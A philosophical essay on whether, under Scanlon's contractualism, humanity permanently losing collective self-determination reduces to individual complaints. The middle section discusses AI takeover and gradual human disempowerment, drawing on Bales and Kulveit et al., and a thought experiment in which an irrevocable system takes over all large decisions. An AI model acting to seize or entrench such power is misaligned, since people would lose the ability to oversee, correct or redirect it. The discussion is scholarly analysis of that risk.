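# Does humanity's loss of collective self-determination reduce to individual complaints?

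## Contractualism and the rule that only individuals can object

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that starts from the idea that people should be able to justify their conduct to one another. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, people may reject a moral principle only for reasons they have as single individuals, on their own behalf. If humanity permanently lost the capacity to govern its own future, the loss would seem to fall on humanity as a whole. Scanlon's rule therefore raises the question of whether the objections to that loss come down to complaints that individual people could make, or whether the theory misses something.

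Scanlon presented the theory in a 1982 article and developed it at length in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, called the book the best work on ethics of the twentieth century. The theory's central claim is that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of general rules of conduct "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement."

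On Scanlon's view, morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, so the word "agreement" can mislead. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented in 2025, he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a pact, actual or hypothetical. His view doesn't involve the bargaining that Thomas Hobbes and his successors had in mind, in which self-interested people settle on rules that benefit everyone. Nor does it use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. The people in Scanlon's theory know their own circumstances, and they take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

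The word "reasonably" in "reasonably reject" makes Scanlon's test depend on the objections people have good reason to make, whether or not they make them. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why this matters with the example of people who think too little of themselves and accept less than their share, or even bad treatment, without protest. If actual acceptance settled what was right, it would be fine to mistreat them.

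### How the test works

Suikkanen's own example is an act that mildly amuses the person who does it and does the victim trivial harm each time, but seriously harms people who suffer it repeatedly. A running joke mocking a colleague would fit. Someone who wants to know whether such jokes are wrong starts with competing principles, here one that permits the jokes and one that forbids them. Real principles are more complicated than "always" or "never". For Scanlon, they are claims that certain considerations are normally sufficient reason to act in some way, and they allow exceptions.

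The next step is to ask how people's lives would go if everyone accepted each principle, not only how a single act would affect them. Scanlon borrows an example from Parfit in which a polluting act takes less than ten cents, or less than a minute of life, from each of many people. If many people act that way, these small losses add up in each person's life. People also want assurance as well as the absence of harm. Someone whose house nobody has yet entered still has reason to want others to accept a principle against entering it.

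Each principle will burden some people more than others, and the test compares the strongest reason any one person has against each. The colleague who hears the joke every day has the strongest reason against the permission, and the would-be joker, who loses a little fun, has the strongest reason against the prohibition. The colleague's reason is plainly stronger, so she can reasonably reject the permission, and the joker cannot reasonably reject the prohibition.

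A principle survives the test if the strongest complaint that any one person has against it is weaker than the strongest complaint that any one person has against each rival principle. Philosophers call this procedure pairwise comparison. It is somewhat less precise than it sounds, since nobody has a scale for the strength of complaints. Scanlon doubts that we have any clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgments about whether it would be sufficient in the face of some opposing reason.

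"Reasonable" here refers to what a person has sufficient reason to do given certain considerations, including other people's reasons, and is not a term of moral praise. Suppose a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more. If I am reasonable, I withdraw my objection. Reasons, unlike pains, can respond to other people's situations in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry draws the contrast with utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce the greatest total well-being, and points out that it would make no sense for someone to withdraw her pain on noticing that another person's was worse.

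Principles apply to everyone, and no one can consult every affected person about her tastes. Scanlon therefore assesses complaints from general positions that people may come to occupy, such as that of someone who relies on a promise or someone who needs rescue. He calls the reasons that go with these positions generic reasons. Suikkanen's examples include the reasons people have to avoid bodily harm, to be able to rely on others' assurances, and to control what happens to their own bodies. These reasons do not depend on anyone's particular aims, so a person who does not care about her bodily safety still has a complaint about bodily harm. The method is less helpful to someone with a very unusual grievance.

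One person can also stand in several positions at once. In one of Parfit's cases, Grey could give an organ to White, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. If only the years counted, White could reject any principle that let Grey keep the organ, a conclusion few people would accept. Scanlon replies that this comparison leaves out what it would be like to live under a principle requiring such donations. Everyone is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient, and White could keep his new organ only until someone else would benefit from it even more. Scanlon thinks White's reason is not sufficient to outweigh everyone's reason to want secure possession of their own organs, though he grants that others may disagree. He thereby counts control and security among the things people can complain of losing.

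### The Transmitter Room

In Scanlon's best-known case, a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on him and is giving him painful electric shocks. He will be in severe pain for an hour unless someone interrupts the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. In Suikkanen's version, the match is the World Cup final and the interruption would last fifteen minutes.

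A utilitarian adds up the losses on each side. Suppose Jones's hour is a thousand times as bad as one viewer's missing a quarter of an hour. A million viewers' total loss is then a thousand times his. Even if the ratio were higher, a large enough audience's total loss would still outweigh his. Adding up many people's smaller complaints so that together they outweigh one person's larger complaint is called aggregation.

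Pairwise comparison does not add the viewers' complaints together. It compares Jones's complaint with each of the million viewers' complaints separately, and his outweighs each one by a thousand to one. No viewer can object on behalf of all the others. The rationale, as Suikkanen (2004) gives it in *What We Owe to Many*, is that nobody experiences the joy of all the viewers added together, so nobody could tell Jones how disappointing it would be to lose it.

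Scanlon excludes adding burdens across people but allows adding them within one life, as the examples of the polluted minutes and the repeated joke show. If some arrangement spoiled every match for the same viewer for forty years, her complaint could include all forty years.

### The two restrictions

Parfit named two limits that Scanlon sets on reasons for rejecting a principle. The first is the individualist restriction. In Scanlon's wording, a principle's justifiability "depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to that principle and alternatives to it". In Parfit's version, people who reject a principle may appeal to its "implications only for ourselves and for other single people". Parfit's version differs slightly in letting one person cite a principle's effects on another, but neither version lets anyone cite the combined burdens of several people.

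The impersonalist restriction is separate. Scanlon writes that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection", and Parfit that "we cannot appeal to claims about the impersonal goodness or badness of outcomes". An impersonal value is one that does not depend on what happens to anyone in particular. Scanlon's examples include the Grand Canyon, which many people think it would be bad to flood even if nobody lost by it. He does not say they are mistaken, and he holds that the pain of animals gives people reason to prevent it and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault. But he places such reasons in a wider morality, outside what people owe to one another. A walker who loved the canyon could still object to the flood on her own account, though the canyon's value alone gives her no ground for rejection.

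A theory can accept either restriction without the other. It might let the viewers pool their disappointments while refusing any appeal to the goodness of the world, or the other way round. A theory that accepts both rules out two natural objections to the end of human self-government. One is that a world in which humanity no longer governs itself is poorer, even if it is worse for nobody. The other is that people have lost something together, beyond what each of them has lost separately. The theory allows only objections that each person can make on her own behalf.

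When a person objects "for herself" is less clear than it looks. Scanlon describes personal reasons as having to do with "the claims and status of individuals in certain positions", but he does not explain in that passage how a person's own claim differs from one she makes on behalf of something she values. The difference is easy enough to see when she values a canyon, but harder to see when she values a form of government in which she took part.

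Contractualists have two reasons for wanting the individualist restriction. If principles must be justifiable to each person, it is natural to look at what each principle means for that person. A rescuer who left Jones to his shocks would have to tell him that a great many small pleasures mattered more, and none of those pleasures is large enough to justify his pain to him. Suikkanen connects this with Philippa Foot's notion of a second-order evil. Besides the pain itself, a victim suffers from knowing that others have dismissed a sound objection for no good reason. People who act on principles that no one could reasonably reject avoid doing this to each other, and Scanlon calls the resulting relationship mutual recognition.

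The restriction also provides an alternative to utilitarianism. Rawls complained that utilitarians overlook the separateness of persons: each person has one life to live and gets nothing from a surplus in somebody else's. Scanlon wanted a theory that explained why this matters. On his account, "the sum of the smaller benefits to others has no justificatory weight", since no individual enjoys that sum. Parfit thought Scanlon could drop both restrictions and still avoid utilitarianism, and that he should.

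### Complaints that are not about well-being

Scanlon counts a reason as impersonal only if it has no tie to the "well-being, claims, or status" of individuals in some position. A personal reason can concern someone's claims or status without involving any loss of welfare. So a person whose comfort, health and pleasures stayed intact might still have a personal reason to object to losing collective self-government.

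The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of individual complaints that don't depend on the size of a burden. In the first, one principle distributes benefits and burdens by race, and another distributes the same benefits and burdens at random. Somebody ends up with the same burden either way, so its size cannot explain what is wrong with the racist principle. The person who rejects that principle objects that using her race as a ground for giving her the burden fails to respect her status as a person. In the second example, a lawn survives as long as at least nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there gives everyone else a ground for complaint, even if the rule they would prefer keeps everybody off the grass. That change would end the insult, though they still couldn't walk on the lawn.

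Scanlon makes the same point about arbitrary favouritism in general. A principle that favours some people's claims over the identical claims of others is open to objection for that reason, apart from any loss it causes the people it disfavours.

Nobody may reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts. That would be circular, since the contractualist test is meant to explain what makes acts wrong. An appeal to rights has a similar problem. As Scanlon points out, a contractualist who said that Grey may keep his organ because he has a right to it would still have to explain what the right is and why it matters. So a person who objects to the end of human self-government cannot just claim that humanity had a right to govern itself. She has to say what the loss does to her. Scanlon's rule allows answers like "it takes away my say" or "it lowers my standing", but that doesn't settle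 whether they are strong enough to justify rejecting a principle.

### Where numbers still count

In the 1998 book, Scanlon made two concessions to numbers, the first of which concerns ties. Five swimmers cling to one rock and one to another as the tide rises, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown, so comparing their complaints one against one produces a tie. Some philosophers think the lifeguard should therefore toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. Scanlon thought the lifeguard must save the five. With one swimmer on each rock, the two claims would balance. If adding four more people to one rock changed nothing, any of the four could object that the lifeguard was treating her life as if it made no difference.

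In a second concession, Scanlon suggested that numbers may also count when one harm is not much smaller than another. A choice between one person's death and the paralysis of a great many others might be such a case. The Transmitter Room doesn't qualify, because missing a stretch of football is a much smaller harm than an hour of electric shocks.

Michael Otsuka found a weakness in the argument about ties. No swimmer on the crowded rock has a stronger personal reason than the lone swimmer, and protesting that their presence makes no difference does not give them one. Scanlon now accepts this. He also says that strict one-against-one comparison was a mistake, because the theory was meant to take everyone's reasons into account and this method fails to do that.

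In the revised account, the lone swimmer deciding whether she may reject a principle of saving the larger group must consider the reasons of all five people in it. Those reasons add up for her as considerations ordinarily do for one person. A father, for example, has more reason to go home early when his wife wants help with a project and his daughter also wants him to hear her practise. The swimmer's reason to live balances the reason of one of the five, but the other four reasons remain, so it would be unreasonable for her to reject the principle.

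The harder task is to show that saving the smaller group would be wrong. If W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other, W will want to reject a principle that would let the lifeguard save the three. She may not cite the deaths of X, Y and Z, because her grounds must be her own. But if the principle is rejected, X, Y and Z live, and their reasons offset those of A, B and C. W's own reason to live is then unopposed, and is sufficient for her to reject the principle. The same argument applies to X, Y and Z, so saving the three would wrong each of the four. Scanlon acknowledges that this is a long argument for a conclusion most people reach at once, but at every step the person who rejects the principle is an individual with a reason of her own.

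This account allows the viewers' reasons, in principle, to add up against Jones, so he needs a new defence. Scanlon now says that those reasons are not relevant to the decision. The number of viewers matters when the company schedules routine maintenance, because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, but not when a man is in agony. Scanlon concedes that judgments of relevance are, broadly speaking, moral judgments, which makes the theory less explanatory than he had hoped and loses the old rule's advantage that it could be applied mechanically.

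The revision could matter for a loss spread over billions of people. Under strict pairwise comparison, one person's small complaint about losing her say in the future is outweighed by any much larger complaint on the other side, however many people share the small one. Under the revised account, the reasons of the others who share it might offset the larger complaint and leave the small one sufficient. Each of these people would first need a complaint of her own, and the others' reasons would have to be judged relevant to the decision. There would also have to be a way to tell how many lesser reasons balance a greater one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

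## What humanity would lose if it no longer governed its future

A person who objects to losing her say in the future must distinguish that loss from the others that would probably come with it. People who lose control of their government often also lose their money, safety and freedom, and contractualism can easily account for complaints about those losses.

Collective self-determination is a group's capacity to decide together how its shared life will go, and to carry out those decisions. Zuehl (2016), in *Collective Self-Determination*, describes it as joint popular control over a society's core institutions. On his account, a well-functioning democracy responds to its people's values, which gives them control of the state. The state can regulate the society's main institutions, so the people control those too. They would lose this control if the state stopped responding to them, or if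 it still responded but could no longer regulate anything important.

Good government is different from self-government. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter published in 2024, describes a benevolent monarch who considers his subjects' interests and lets them put their case, though they have no power over what he decides. He might also leave them free to choose their own partners, careers and homes, so private liberty can survive without self-government. Conversely, a self-governing people can make itself poor or vote away its members' liberties.

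Equality and self-determination can also exist without each other. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, point to J. S. Mill's proposal to give well-educated people extra votes. Citizens would then have unequal power, but they could still direct their government together. If no citizen had any political power, they would all be perfectly equal but would direct nothing.

### What "disempowerment" covers

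Much of the recent discussion of humanity losing control concerns AI, and writers use "disempowerment" for several different losses. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from two senses of power and distinguishes three of these losses.

Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not do. It doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, has power over players who consent to the training and benefit from it. When power-over is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination, and one party can dominate another without using the power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales focuses mainly on people's capacity to build flourishing lives, by finding food and shelter and forming social ties, and calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation. His third category, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of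 influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and powerful, and her patients can do more than before. So AI systems could become very capable without disempowering people. Whether they disempowered people would depend on how they acquired their capacities and what they used them for. A system that took the resources people live on would incapacitate them even if it never gave anyone an order.

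Disenfranchisement comes closest to the loss of collective self-determination, but the two are not the same. Bales counts humanity as having influence even if that influence depends on the whims of a single human dictator. A world dictator would therefore end collective self-determination without disenfranchising humanity. If an AI system then deposed him, humanity would be disenfranchised, but his subjects would lose no say, because they already had none. Bales observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

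Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves open whether this would be bad, or would even count as disempowerment. People in this scenario would still govern their own affairs. Lovett and Zuehl, discussing a different question, remark that it matters more to Californians to decide California's policies than to decide those of Massachusetts. If they are right, humanity could have no say over distant stars and still keep most of what makes self-government worth having.

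### Losing control without a takeover

Bales is concerned with AI systems that actively seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through ordinary competition, as AI replaces them in one role after another. According to the paper, people now influence the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human workers and customers.

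The implicit kind is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy's output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of that output has gone to pay for labour. People in rich places can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to let them be represented, and it would have much less of one if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Firms that insisted on human oversight might lose out to firms that did not, so the shift from people to AI could go ahead even if hardly anyone wanted it.

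Kulveit and colleagues expect that in the worst version people would struggle to meet their basic needs. In a milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps through owning capital or receiving a basic income, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level, they write, humanity would lose enormous potential because it could no longer direct resources toward ends it chose.

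This description of the loss includes both the better lives people might have had with those resources and the choosing itself. Testing whether choosing matters on its own requires a case in which people get the better lives anyway.

### The handover case

Lovett and Zuehl offer a starting point with a thought experiment from Zuehl's dissertation. A reliable deity creates an algorithm for making laws. When someone enters the current social conditions, the algorithm produces perfectly just laws. A country could amend its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl grant that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to do this, but they think it would still lose something important.

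The handover case extends the example to all of humanity. All large decisions pass to a system that no human can redirect, including decisions about war, the shape of the economy, which technologies to develop and whether to settle other planets. Everyone's welfare is secure, people run their private lives as they please, and no one has power or rank over anyone else. The arrangement is permanent.

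It matters that the handover is permanent. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies in which elders make the important decisions but depend entirely on the community's support. Villagers who could easily remove their elders help determine whether the elders rule, even if they have no influence over what the elders decide. A people that could switch the algorithm off would be in a similar position, but in the handover case nobody can.

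The case must also specify how the system treats people's wishes. If it reliably carried out whatever they voted for, it would be hard to say that they had lost control. So suppose the system considers their wishes, as the benevolent monarch considers his subjects' interests, but nothing people do can make it follow those wishes.

Most of the usual complaints about losing self-government do not arise here. No one can complain of unjust laws or poverty. No one can complain that a ruling class looks down on them either, because all humans are equally powerless.

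Complaints about coercion are harder to remove. Many philosophers hold that self-government matters because the state forces people to do things, and this force is compatible with their freedom only if it reflects their own will. Lovett and Zuehl answer that coercion is plausibly a relationship between agents, so a mere algorithm cannot coerce anyone. This answer seems inadequate if human police officers and judges enforce the algorithm's laws, since they are agents. The people they arrest might complain that this force does not reflect anything citizens decided. Supposing that everyone complies willingly would avoid this problem, but the case would then look less like any society people know.

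A related difficulty is that a system with a will of its own might dominate people even if it treated them well. Bales mentions Robert Sparrow's argument that people should want to avoid AI domination even where the AI doesn't use its power. The handover case works best with a system that has no will, like the deity's algorithm. If a real AI system had a will, people might have a further complaint about having a master, but they could make the same complaint about a human master.

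With all this removed, Lovett and Zuehl still find a loss, and they think the natural explanation is that people no longer have any influence over their government. According to Zuehl's dissertation, such influence lets people regard their institutions as extensions of their own agency. It also lets the institutions express people's values, which helps them feel at home in their society. Even if the institutions in the handover case suited people perfectly, those institutions would be the work of someone else or of no one.

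Some philosophers doubt this intuition because they find the algorithm too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl reply that it is a high-tech version of an old democratic worry about constitutions that bind the living to the decisions of the dead. A reader might be more wary of the permanence, since people have excellent reasons never to grant irrevocable power to anything, and these reasons are hard to put aside just because a philosopher stipulates that nothing will go wrong. The reluctance may therefore be ordinary prudence. We can test this by imagining the system after ten thousand years without an error, when there would be little risk left to worry about. If the people living under it still seem to lack something, risk cannot be the whole explanation, though readers may differ about whether they do.

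### The case for saying that nothing is lost

Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff both trace democracy's value to equality and deny that self-government has value of its own. If they are right, nobody in the handover case has lost anything worth having for its own sake, and there is no complaint for contractualism to account for.

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that democracy is justified because it "realizes a kind of autonomy or self-government" or because it gives people valuable civic activities. In his view, political inequality is objectionable because it helps to create a social hierarchy, something like a caste system. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, reports that Kolodny links his ideal of non-subordination to a kind of freedom, "having no other individual as master". A system with no will of its own would not obviously be another individual, and nobody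 gains a human master in the handover case. According to Lovett and Zuehl, Kolodny accepts a similar result about entrenched constitutions, which is that if they are objectionable, it is only because of their effects.

Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* starts by asking why people should obey a democratic law that they believe, perhaps correctly, to be mistaken. One common answer is that a person who disobeys gives her own judgement an unfair special status. Viehoff thinks this misdescribes her, because she acts for the reason that justice requires something, not merely that she judges it does, and so claims no privilege for her own opinion. He also concludes that Thomas Christiano's argument that obedience shows public respect for fellow citizens as equals supports having democratic institutions but doesn't establish a duty to obey them.

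Viehoff's own answer appeals to relationships between equals, which are valuable in themselves and require people to keep certain considerations out of their dealings with each other. People can avoid acting on those considerations by obeying the outcome of an egalitarian procedure. For this purpose it matters that "none of us has more of a say than any other", not that each person has a positive say. Viehoff notes that coin flips and drawing lots also uphold political equality, and that his argument may bear on their authority too. The same would seem to hold for a lawmaking algorithm that nobody controls.

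That argument is only about authority, so someone could accept it and still value a positive say for another reason. Viehoff goes further in his 2017 article "The Truth in Political Instrumentalism," which Lovett and Zuehl cite as clear evidence that he rejects self-government as an intrinsic value of democracy. They think a contrast between private and political choice has persuaded both him and Kolodny. Someone who chooses a career settles the matter herself, whereas a voter only contributes to a decision that is not up to her. If autonomy requires that things be up to oneself, citizens never had it in politics, and a handover cannot take it from them.

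David Estlund raises a related doubt about the phrase "collective self-rule". It suggests that democracy can spare people from being ruled against their will, and he suspects that nobody has shown how. He points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will would also be a right against democracy, because outvoted citizens have to live with decisions they opposed.

Doubts of this kind don't always imply that a handover would be harmless. *Self-Government* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on constitutional theory, rejects attempts to define self-government as rule by the will of the people, but defends a more modest conception that emphasises egalitarian collective decision-making. A handover would still end self-government in this sense, because people would no longer make the decisions. This leaves open whether they would lose anything besides a particular form of equality.

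### Lovett and Zuehl's answer

Lovett and Zuehl respond to the contrast between private and political choice with their idea of joint authorship. They argue that people can bring something about through a shared intention, even though none of them individually controls the result. If they are right, self-government could be a kind of autonomy, but they need other arguments to show that democracy's value isn't only a matter of equality.

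One objection to Kolodny's view is that, if a theory is concerned only with relations of power, it implies that a society where nobody had any power could realise everything intrinsically valuable about democracy without being a democracy. Kolodny could accept this. He already accepts something close to it when he says that entrenched constitutions are no threat in themselves, so the argument mostly shows what his view commits him to.

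Two other examples come from everyday politics and don't depend on an intuition about a deity's algorithm. A citizen who never votes or takes an interest in public affairs seems to miss part of what is good about democracy, even though the people who do vote are not her masters. It is also disquieting if most voters are ignorant and reason badly, apart from the bad policies that result, and making everyone equally ignorant would not help. Lovett and Zuehl infer that part of democracy's value lies in governing oneself with some knowledge and thought. These examples are more persuasive than the algorithm because they are familiar, although a sceptic could still suspect that the disquiet about ignorance has more to do with its likely effects than Lovett and Zuehl allow.

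Lovett and Zuehl also draw on Viehoff's comparison of valuable relations among citizens to friendships. If the norms of friendship were entirely fixed, so that friends always had to be polite and could never agree to be sarcastic with each other, friends might be perfectly equal, but their friendships would be worse. Laws set many of the expectations citizens have of one another, such as how much tax to pay or whether to vote, and Lovett and Zuehl conclude that civic relationships are better when citizens can shape those expectations. They note that Viehoff has made a very similar point.

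This gives an egalitarian a reason to regret the handover, but perhaps a small one. A sufficiently attentive system could change the norms whenever people's values changed, and let them be as sarcastic as they liked. People could then complain only that they had not made the change themselves. Anyone who thinks that matters already accepts, at least in part, that self-government has value of its own. Sceptics can still deny that it does, but only if they accept that humanity could give up every large decision forever and, if all went well, have nothing to regret.

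### Whether humanity governs itself now

Even if self-government is valuable, humanity may have none to lose. It has no common government and has never held a common vote. Many people live under rulers they cannot remove, and wars, markets and new technologies regularly produce results that nobody chose. Humanity may also be the wrong group to consider. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* holds that the ideal of self-determination supports individual and collective autonomy rights. If the groups with such rights are separate peoples, the lack of a world government need not be a failure of self-determination.

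Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment offers a partial reply. They point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and would eventually collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. People, including those with no vote, have therefore always had some influence over their institutions. But people can have influence without collective self-determination, as when millions of customers each buy coffee and affect what happens without deciding anything together.

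A better reply is that many peoples already govern themselves to some degree, and that several of them make some large decisions together by agreement. The handover would end all of this, which would be a loss even if "humanity's self-determination" only meant the self-determination of many separate peoples.

What humanity as a whole would lose depends on what it means to have self-government. A group may govern itself, be able to do so, or merely be free of an outside ruler, and some of these can be true without the others.

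In *Democracy as a Modally Demanding Value*, Southwood imagines a powerful state, Pugnatia, that occupies Pacifistia to take its uranium. Pugnatia lets the Pacifistians elect governments and run their domestic affairs, so long as they don't interfere with its economic and military aims. Southwood says that the Pacifistians lack self-rule because they govern themselves only with Pugnatia's permission, and self-rule requires that a people would go on governing itself in a range of other circumstances. He thinks democrats have reason to object even if a nastier neighbour would otherwise have invaded and taken over everything, in which case the occupation makes the loss of self-government less likely.

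Humanity is nearly the reverse of Pacifistia. It has no outside ruler, but as a single body it exercises very little self-government. Being free of an outside ruler doesn't give it the capacity to govern itself, because on Lovett and Zuehl's account a group has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. The labourers who built the pyramids could not collectively decide to build cubes or go back to their farms, because anyone who started organising the others would have been executed. By that standard, humanity currently lacks many options. It cannot simply decide to abolish war, for instance, although nearly everyone might be glad if it did.

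Still, the obstacles to abolishing war are mostly other people, and people can sometimes change each other's minds or build institutions that make cooperation easier. After a handover, no amount of persuasion or organising would give people control of the large decisions. Humanity now has only a partial capacity to govern its future, and it would lose the chance to gain the full capacity.

The chance for humanity to govern itself still has value despite its poor record so far. Lovett and Zuehl observe that parents may owe their grown-up children the opportunity to make their own decisions even when the children's choices are not authentically their own. They suggest that people's claims to self-government may likewise depend relatively little on whether they will realise its full value. A group that governs itself badly, or hardly at all, could still have a claim to the conditions for self-government.

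The objection does change the size of the loss and who suffers it. A citizen of a working democracy would lose a say she already has, while someone under a dictatorship would lose the prospect of ever getting one.

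## What it means for a collective loss to reduce to individual complaints

The citizen of a democracy and the dictator's subject can each object to the handover on her own behalf. To say that humanity's loss reduces to such objections could mean that humanity is nothing more than its members, or that only individuals can be worse off for losing self-government. It could also mean that each person has her own separate claim against the loss, or that the case against the handover is only as strong as the strongest complaint one person could make. Plenty of philosophers accept some of these claims and reject others.

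### Four questions that "reduce" runs together

One question is whether a group is anything more than its members. A university department seems to remain the same department when its staff leave and others replace them. Christian List and Philip Pettit go further, according to Peter Jones's *Group Rights* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that states, churches and companies can be agents, because they form beliefs and desires and act on them with some consistency. In their view, a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but do not reduce to them. Jeremy Waldron makes a more modest point in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*. Even when a group decides by majority vote, its decision is more than the decisions of the people in the majority, because a rule is needed to turn their votes into the group's decision.

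None of this settles whose good is at stake. List and Pettit believe that groups are real agents, but they hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures. Dwight Newman thinks that groups have interests beyond the combined interests of their members, but he too says that the well-being of individual people is what ultimately matters. Miodrag Jovanović disagrees with all three because he thinks a group can have value apart from anything it does for its members.

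People who care only about individuals may still need to ask how a group is faring. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, gives the example of women who changed what some twentieth-century societies expected of them at home and at work. This altered the choices open to women not yet born, whom nobody could have identified. It made sense to ask whether the change was good for women as a group, although the reason for asking was its effect on individual lives. Similarly, people can judge what a permanent handover would do to humanity without knowing who will be alive to complain about it.

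Whose good is at stake is also a separate question from who holds the claim. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, Altman and Wellman (2009) accept that only individual lives matter morally in the end, but argue that a legitimate state's right to self-determination is irreducible to the rights of its citizens. Wellman explains why these views are awkward to combine in *The Paradox of Group Autonomy* (2010). He looks for a reason to respect a group's self-determination that is consistent with the view that only individuals have ultimate value. He considers the value of the group itself, individual autonomy and individual well-being, and finds none of these accounts fully adequate.

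Finally, a claim may get its strength from people who do not hold it. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Adina Preda uses Joseph Raz's example of a journalist who has her own right to protect her sources, though that right is justified partly by the public's interest in what she reports. Preda finds something similar in class actions, where each person sues over her own right but it takes many people's interests together to establish a breach of duty.

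Scanlon's individualist restriction concerns only who can object and what gives an objection its strength, so a contractualist could agree with List and Pettit that states are agents, and with Lyon that it is often useful to ask how a group is doing. For a contractualist, the loss of collective self-determination reduces to individual complaints if a single person can make every part of the objection on her own behalf, with whatever strength her own situation gives it.

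### "Their" claim and "its" claim

A severally held claim is one that each member of a group has separately, even if they have it because they belong to the group. For example, every member of a university may have a right to use its library, and a librarian who turns one of them away wrongs that person, not the university. A citizen's right to vote is similar.

A jointly held claim belongs to several people together and to none of them alone. Preda compares this to lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where each person's effort is necessary but only their combined effort is enough. Jones imagines a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety isn't enough to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might be. If so, they jointly have a claim that none of them has alone. This claim rests on the moral standing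 of the individual pedestrians, who don't have to form an organisation or any entity beyond themselves. Raz sets out conditions for when people have such a claim.

A corporate claim belongs to a group as a single entity with moral standing of its own. Suppose it is in a football club's interest to drop a player who has lost his form. As a member, he shares the club's interest in winning, though he would much rather play. That interest is the club's in the first place, and the members share it only because they belong to the club. Jones describes a jointly held right as "their" right and a corporate right as "its" right. He calls the joint kind "collective", a word many other writers use for the corporate kind.

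Sceptics about group rights usually deny that a group could have moral standing apart from its members. This objection applies to corporate claims but largely not to jointly held ones. However, a group can have a corporate claim against its own members, as when a club disciplines a player, whereas people who hold a claim jointly cannot hold it against themselves. This difference matters more for humanity than for most groups, because a people usually asserts its right to self-determination against outsiders, such as an occupying power, but humans would probably carry out the handover themselves. If the claim were joint, everyone else would presumably have to hold it against the people who made the decision.

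One event can give rise to both individual and collective complaints. In *Self-determination as a basic human right*, Holder imagines owning a flat in a large complex when the government sets up a "Ministry of Condominium Affairs" to run the building in place of the owners. She thinks that, without a compelling reason for the takeover, both she and the owners as a whole would have grounds for complaint. Her own complaint is easy to explain, because decisions about the building affect how she organises her time and money. It is harder to say whether the owners' collective complaint includes anything beyond what each owner could say individually.

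Jones argues that the right to collective self-determination can only belong to a group. When a population decides its political future, he says, we cannot understand its decision as many people exercising their individual self-determination at the same moment, though each may have her own right to take part. A contractualist might accept this account of the right and still ask whether its loss gives anyone a reason to object beyond the reasons individuals have. As the journalist's case shows, the holder of a right need not be the only person whose interests support it.

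### A complaint about self-government before a body that hears individuals

The UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990) shows what can happen to a collective claim when only individuals may bring complaints. The band is a Cree community in northern Alberta whose members had long hunted, trapped and fished over about 10,000 square kilometres. In February 1984 its chief, Bernard Ominayak, complained to the Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that Canada had allowed Alberta's government to take the band's territory for the benefit of private companies, for example by leasing it for oil and gas exploration. He relied on article 1 of the Covenant, which gives all peoples the right to determine their political status, pursue their own development and dispose of their natural resources.

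Canada replied that the band was only one of 582 in the country and was not a "people". It also argued that the complaints procedure was open only to people whose individual rights had been breached, while self-determination was a collective right. The Committee never decided whether the band was a people, but in 1987 it agreed with Canada about the procedure and ruled that Ominayak, as an individual, could not claim to be the victim of a violation of article 1, which concerns rights "conferred upon peoples, as such".

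The Committee let the case proceed under article 27, which protects the right of people belonging to minorities to enjoy their own culture "in community with the other members of their group". It read this right as covering economic and social activities that are part of a community's culture. In March 1990 it found that historical inequities and more recent developments threatened the band's way of life and culture, and violated article 27 for as long as they continued.

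Much of the original complaint remained after this change. Ominayak had complained from the start about the band's lost livelihood. He asked the Committee for help in convincing Canada that the band's existence was in danger and that Canada was responsible, and he said the band wasn't seeking a ruling on territorial rights. The finding gave the band some of the help it wanted.

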